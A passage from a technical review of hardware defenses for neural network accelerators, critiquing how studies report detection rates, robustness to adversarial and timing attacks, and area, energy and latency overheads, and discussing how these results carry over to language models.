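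The random weight dropping in *DNNShield* may still make attacks harder. Of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied, the one that randomly switches off values was the hardest to evade. On CIFAR-10, attackers had to make changes about five times as large to evade it, but those changes were still invisible. *DNNShield*'s 88% detection rate on ResNet50 is unlikely to hold against an attacker who tunes the attack well.

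In *SINAI*, strong optimizing attacks do worse against noise than simple ones. On CIFAR-10, the EAD attack reduced a ResNet-18 without noise to 0% accuracy, but with 90% noise the network kept 80% accuracy, almost as much as on normal images. The simpler PGD attack lowered the accuracy of the network with 90% noise to 67%, even though PGD has a fixed limit on how much it can change an image and EAD doesn't. The Carlini-Wagner attack shows the same pattern as EAD.

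Liu and colleagues explain that these attacks depend on precise optimization and become ineffective or unstable under noise. Three other noise defenses in their comparison behave similarly, which supports the explanation. But the attacks could fail this way even if adversarial images still exist. Each attack also ran for at most 100 iterations per search, and Tramèr and colleagues considered even 1,000 somewhat low for these two attacks.

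Liu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far their noise can shift the gradient, and argue that more noise makes the attacker's optimization less effective. That effect is close to a definition of gradient masking. The bound is only a maximum, so it doesn't show that the noise shifts the gradient much.

Averaging over repeated runs didn't help against *SINAI* either, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its two sources of noise. But averaging also did 0.7 points worse than plain PGD on the network without noise, where there is nothing to average out, so its failure against *SINAI* is only weak evidence that the noise was the cause. Because the errors in *SINAI* appear not to change between runs, an attacker would have to average over slightly different images instead. Tramèr and colleagues did this with 20,000 random points per step to break the defense that keeps only the largest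 values.

When gradients are masked, a one-step attack can work better than an iterative one, but *SINAI* does not show this sign. Its accuracy was 69% under a one-step attack and slightly lower, 67%, under the iterative attack PGD, as expected if the gradients are still of some use to an attacker.

*2-in-1 Accelerator* looks better by these standards. A gradient-free attack did less damage than PGD, and the designers' ensemble attack did more. Fu and colleagues base their case for the method on how poorly attacks transfer between bit widths, but transfer is a weak test because, according to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time.

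Random defenses also give the attacker another chance with every submission. Suppose an image fools the network at only one of 13 equally likely bit widths. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{12}{13}\right)^n,$$

which is 8% for one attempt and 55% for ten. Designers should therefore report how often the same image succeeds over repeated runs.

Samavatian and colleagues tested approximate multipliers and random bit widths, though they were not on the teams that proposed these defenses. They used standard high-confidence attacks, some aimed at a fixed bit width, so their tests don't show whether either defense would withstand an attack designed for it.

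### How many alarms are real

A detector can be fairly accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. If *a* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{a\,d}{a\,d+(1-a)\,f}.$$

The published rates for *DNNShield* on ResNet50 are 88% detection and 6% false positives. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a million inputs contain 100 attacks and 999,900 normal inputs. The detector flags 88 of the attacks and 59,994 of the normal inputs, so only 88 of its 60,082 alarms, about 0.15%, are real.

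The next table shows the share of real alarms for other cases, with the detection rate kept at 88%.

| Attacks among the inputs | False positive rate 6% | 1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12.9% | 47.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% | 8.1% | 89.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% | 0.87% | 46.8% |

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Even 1% is far too high when attacks are rare, and a designer who lowers it by moving the threshold will also catch fewer attacks. An attacker who adapts to the defense increases the ratio of false alarms to detected attacks, because the detection rate falls while the false alarms continue.

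How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. A person who spends ten seconds on each of the 60,082 alarms needs 167 hours to check them all. A camera at 30 frames a second produces a million images in just over nine hours, so 18 people would have to work without a break to find 88 attacks. If the device drops the flagged images instead, losing 6% of images may be acceptable, and the detector still blocks most attacks that aren't designed to evade it.

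### Attacks on the running time

An attacker can slow the chip down without causing a wrong answer by submitting images that leave *DNNShield* undecided. These images take far longer to process than the reported average.

An image that causes a delay is probably easier to make than one that fools the classifier. The classifier can still label it correctly, as long as the average distance between the clean and noisy answers stays between the two inner thresholds. An attacker with access to the network can search for such an image directly. Someone without access can submit ordinary photographs, time the answers and keep the photographs that took longest. The detector accepts undecided images as normal, so these inputs wouldn't raise an alarm.

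Suppose that VGG16 takes 10 milliseconds per image without the defense and 20 with it, and that a new image arrives every 25 milliseconds. The chip normally keeps up. By the rough estimate from the earlier section, an image that needs four noisy passes takes 39.6 milliseconds. If a share *s* of the images are of this kind, the average time is

$$20+19.6\,s\ \text{milliseconds},$$

which exceeds 25 once *s* is above about a quarter. With a maximum of eight passes, about a tenth of the images is enough. From then on, unprocessed images pile up or the device has to skip some. The extra passes also drain a battery faster.

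Other designs have the same weakness to different degrees. The detector in *RobustEdge* saves 66% of its energy by stopping early on easy images, so an attacker who prevents early stopping on every image can nearly triple the detector's energy use. *Ptolemy*'s cumulative thresholds require more sorting when an image activates a larger number of important neurons. By contrast, the detector by Sterneck and colleagues already uses the most energy on images that it accepts, so an attacker can't raise the total on ResNet18 above the 1.05x it reaches in normal operation.

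Besides allowing fewer passes, a designer can make *DNNShield* reject undecided images instead of accepting them. This would at least flag slow images, but it would also flag a larger number of normal images.

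## Can overhead figures from different studies be compared?

Two of the monitors described so far each add 0.08 mm² to an accelerator that runs AlexNet, but Gan and colleagues designed theirs for a 15-nanometre process, while the one in *BARE-AI* is for a 28-nanometre process. If area grows with the square of the process size, the rule *BARE-AI* applies to its own baseline, Gan and colleagues' monitor would take up about 0.28 mm² at 28 nanometres, 3.5 times the area of the *BARE-AI* monitor. Many published overheads need a correction like this before anyone can compare them, and the papers often omit the information needed to make it.

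### How researchers obtained the figures

An FPGA design running on a board gives the most reliable running times because the circuit uses real memory and a real clock. Its counts of lookup tables and memory blocks are exact for that device. Power figures are less certain because some, such as those from Rouhani and colleagues, come from the design software. Overhead percentages from FPGAs also don't transfer to ASICs. An FPGA's multiplier blocks are compact fixed circuits, but added logic has to use lookup tables, which take up far more silicon than the same logic on an ASIC.

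Most of the ASIC figures come from synthesis, in which software turns a description of a circuit into logic gates and adds up their area and power. A simulator then counts clock cycles and memory accesses for each network. Fu and colleagues used a commercial 28-nanometre process. Gan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used free libraries that describe hypothetical processes for research and teaching, so no factory could make exactly those circuits. Synthesis shows differences more accurately than absolute values, because many of the errors cancel when the same tools and assumptions produce both the baseline and the defended design. The accuracy of the running time depends on how well the simulator models the time the chip spends waiting for memory.

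An overhead figure is even less reliable when the accelerator's area is scaled from another chip, as *BARE-AI* does with Eyeriss. For networks larger than AlexNet, the paper assumes that area grows with the number of MACs to the power of 0.6. VGG-16 needs about 15.5 billion MACs per image, 21 times as many as AlexNet, so its accelerator should be about 6.3 times as large, or 14 mm². The paper lists 6.78 mm², exactly three times the AlexNet area. Unless the paper counts MACs differently, the monitor's share of the area on VGG-16 should be 1.8% instead of 3.8%.

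Measurements on a manufactured chip avoid these problems. In *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks*, Maji, Lee and colleagues (2023) made and measured a defended accelerator in a 28-nanometre process, but it protects against a different threat, an attacker who uses electromagnetic pulses to corrupt the weights, the inputs or the calculation. To detect corruption, the designers turn the last bit of every weight into a parity bit, which makes the number of 1s even, and encrypt the weights in blocks of 64. Changing one encrypted bit scrambles the whole block after decryption, so each weight has a 50% chance of passing its parity check. The chance that all 64 pass is 0.5⁶⁴, which is practically zero. The same encryption circuit also runs as a sensor during the calculation, because a pulse strong enough to disturb the MAC units is likely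 to disturb it too.

A small area overhead is not evidence of a small energy overhead, because a circuit that switches on every clock cycle can use far more energy than expected from its size. The protection on Maji and colleagues' chip, which detected all 300,000 errors they introduced, added 5.9% to the area but raised energy per MAC by 37%, from 1.37 to 1.88 picojoules. Only the area figure appears in the abstract. Meyers's voltage sensors increased lookup table use on an FPGA by 2.3% and power by 31%.

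Lammie and colleagues also used a manufactured chip, but they measured robustness, not the cost of a defense. The noise is part of the chip, so there is no undefended version to compare it with. Their simulation closely matched the real chip's accuracy on normal images (84.85% versus 84.31%). However, *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* (2022) reports that software emulation of such chips often overestimates accuracy because it models their flaws incompletely.

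### The size of the baseline

Suppose that a defense needs a fixed area *F* plus an area that grows in proportion to the accelerator's own area *A*, with a factor *g*. The overhead is then

$$\frac{F+gA}{A}=\frac{F}{A}+g .$$

The first term shrinks as the accelerator grows and the second doesn't. The monitor in *BARE-AI* has both parts. The small neural network that decides whether the weights have changed always takes up 0.043 mm², while the counters that supply its data need more area for larger networks:

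| Network | Accelerator area | Decision network | Counters | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.26 mm² | 1.9% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 3.39 mm² | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.52 mm² | 1.0% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| VGG-16 | 6.78 mm² | 0.6% | 3.2% | 3.8% |

The decision network is the same circuit in every row, so its share of the area falls by two thirds as the accelerator gets larger. The total overhead stays near 4% only because the counters grow. The same decision network would add 8.6% to the area of a very small 0.5 mm² accelerator and 0.04% to that of a 100 mm² chip.

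A larger baseline can even raise the percentage. When Gan and colleagues enlarged their array from 400 to 1,024 MAC units, the area overhead rose from 5.2% to 6.4%, so the area of the added circuits must have grown by a factor about 23% larger than the accelerator's. They don't explain why, but the detector's memory may have had to grow with the array while the accelerator's main memory stayed the same.

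The choice of baseline can also turn an increase into a saving. The basic core in *SINAI* is 5.8% larger than a plain 16-bit core but 8.3% smaller than one that already has low-precision circuits and can skip outputs. A designer should compare it with the core that the product would otherwise contain.

An energy overhead percentage depends on whether the baseline includes off-chip memory, which Fu and colleagues found used most of the energy in their simulations. Maji and colleagues measured a 37% increase in energy per MAC. If off-chip memory used two thirds of a device's energy and the defense didn't change that amount, the same circuit would add only about 12% to the device's total.

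### Three comparisons by rival designers

A few papers compare a new accelerator directly with an older defense. In each of the three cases below, the new accelerator's designers made the comparison, and their design performed better.

Gan and colleagues compared *Ptolemy* with DeepFense by running both on the same simulated accelerator to protect ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They used what they call a best-effort reimplementation of DeepFense and took its accuracy figures from the original paper. *Ptolemy*'s least accurate variant, FwAb, was more accurate than DeepFense with 16 defenders by an average of 0.11, although *Ptolemy*'s lead against the Carlini-Wagner attack was only 0.03 (0.96 compared with 0.93). FwAb's latency overhead was 89% lower, and its energy overhead 59% lower, than that of DeepFense with a single defender.

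These reductions are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. On the same network with CIFAR-100, FwAb adds about 110% to the running time. If that is 89% less than DeepFense adds, DeepFense with one defender must add about 1,000%. By the operation count given earlier, it should add only about 100%, in which case FwAb would have added 11% in this test. Either the reimplementation of DeepFense was very slow, or FwAb added about a tenth as much running time here as in the main results.

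Fu and colleagues report the largest ratio, with their accelerator achieving up to 36.5 times the throughput per unit of area of DNNGuard, based on published figures for DNNGuard. They equalized the areas and adjusted the energy for the manufacturing process when comparing their accelerator with Bit Fusion, but they describe no such steps for DNNGuard. If DNNGuard's area were for a 65-nanometre process, for example, the process difference alone could account for a factor of 5.4. The two chips also do different work, because only DNNGuard runs a second network.

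The way they average over bit widths probably inflates the ratio further. By the cycle counts given earlier, their MAC unit completes 0.43 multiplications per cycle if one averages the speeds for 4 to 8 bits, and 0.21 for 4 to 16 bits. The first number is 2.05 times the second. The published advantages for the two ranges differ by nearly the same factor, 2.00 to 2.04, which suggests that they are averages of speeds. But a chip that uses every width equally often spends most of its time on the slow ones, so its real throughput is one divided by the average time. That gives 0.33 and 0.10 multiplications per cycle. The adjusted columns apply this correction and ignore any waiting for memory:

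| Network | 4 to 8 bits, published | 4 to 8 bits, adjusted | 4 to 16 bits, published | 4 to 16 bits, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 36.5x | 28x | 17.9x | 8.7x |
| VGG-16 | 19.3x | 15x | 9.5x | 4.6x |
| ResNet-50 | 12.8x | 9.8x | 6.4x | 3.1x |

Their main robustness results use 4 to 16 bits, so the last column is the relevant one. In that column, the remaining advantage on ResNet-50 is about threefold, before adjusting for the detector or the process.

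Liu and colleagues plot robust accuracy against the reduction in energy-delay product for six defenses. They place three software methods that add noise at exactly 1, meaning no change, but write elsewhere that existing noise methods require extra computation during inference, so those three should be below 1. The fourth defense is the random-width accelerator by Fu and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues don't explain how they modelled it. The other two are versions of *SINAI*, with reductions of up to about 40 times. On ResNet-18, multiplying the faster version's 7.4x speed-up by its 5.56x energy saving gives 41, but a battery would last only 5.56 times as long.

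### From image classifiers to language models

Nearly all of these figures are for AlexNet, VGG and ResNet classifiers, which date from 2012 to 2015. Even among these, the choice of network strongly affects overhead, as FwAb's very different figures for AlexNet and ResNet18 show. Gan and colleagues considered these two networks at the high end of what researchers tested in 2020, and their AlexNet classifies only 55% of normal ImageNet pictures correctly.

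There is less evidence for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Liu and colleagues timed only part of a small vision transformer. Lammie and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a language model, only in simulation, where analog noise again made attacks less effective. *BARE-AI* reports energy overheads of 2.8% to 3.0% for language models with up to about a billion weights, but it gives area and running time only for the four image classifiers.

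The most detailed timings are for software. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) presents a defense against flipped bits in a language model's weights and measures it on an Nvidia H200, a data-center GPU. A language model processes the whole prompt at once in the prefill phase, then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time in the decode phase. The defense added 5.2% to 14.1% to prefill time and 0.5% to 9.8% to decode time across four models, and increased storage by less than 0.6%. The paper also tests rival defenses with the same multiplication routine and number formats, which makes the comparison fairer than the three above. One rival, RADAR, had a low overhead in prefill, but its overhead in decode depended strongly on the model, which a single percentage for inference would not show.

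Area overheads should carry over to transformers better than running-time overheads. Transformers also consist mostly of MACs, so a comparator or multiplexer beside each MAC unit takes up the same area whichever network the chip runs. Running time depends on whether arithmetic or memory access limits the chip's speed. During decode, the chip reads nearly all the weights to produce each token and does little arithmetic with them, so memory access is usually the limit. A defense that adds arithmetic may then add almost no running time, while one that adds memory traffic slows the chip more than it does on an image classifier.

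If DNNShield's noisy second pass dropped half of a language model's 8-bit weights, it would need 62.5% of the normal memory traffic, including the mask. If memory traffic alone determined speed, one noisy pass per token would raise the total runtime to about 1.63 times that of the undefended model. This is close to the ratios for image classifiers, but nobody has shown that DNNShield's detector would recognize a manipulated prompt.

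Some designs would need more fundamental changes to work with language models. *Ptolemy* stores a path for each class, and AdvScan stores a power trace for each. A language model's classes are the tokens it can produce, often more than 100,000, compared with 1,000 classes in ImageNet. Attackers also usually change a prompt's words instead of making tiny numerical changes, so the detection rates for images may not hold.

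### What a study should report

Researchers could make most of these corrections unnecessary by reporting:

- the added area in square millimetres, or the count of each FPGA part, with the process or device
- the baseline's area, number of MAC units, bit width and memory
- time and energy per input with and without the defense on the same chip, and whether the energy includes off-chip memory
- which figures they measured, which they simulated and which they scaled from another chip
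- the slowest case as well as the average, with averages taken over times instead of speeds
- the undefended network's results with the same sparsity and number formats
- detection rates for the exact circuit whose cost they report
- for language models, separate figures for prefill and decode
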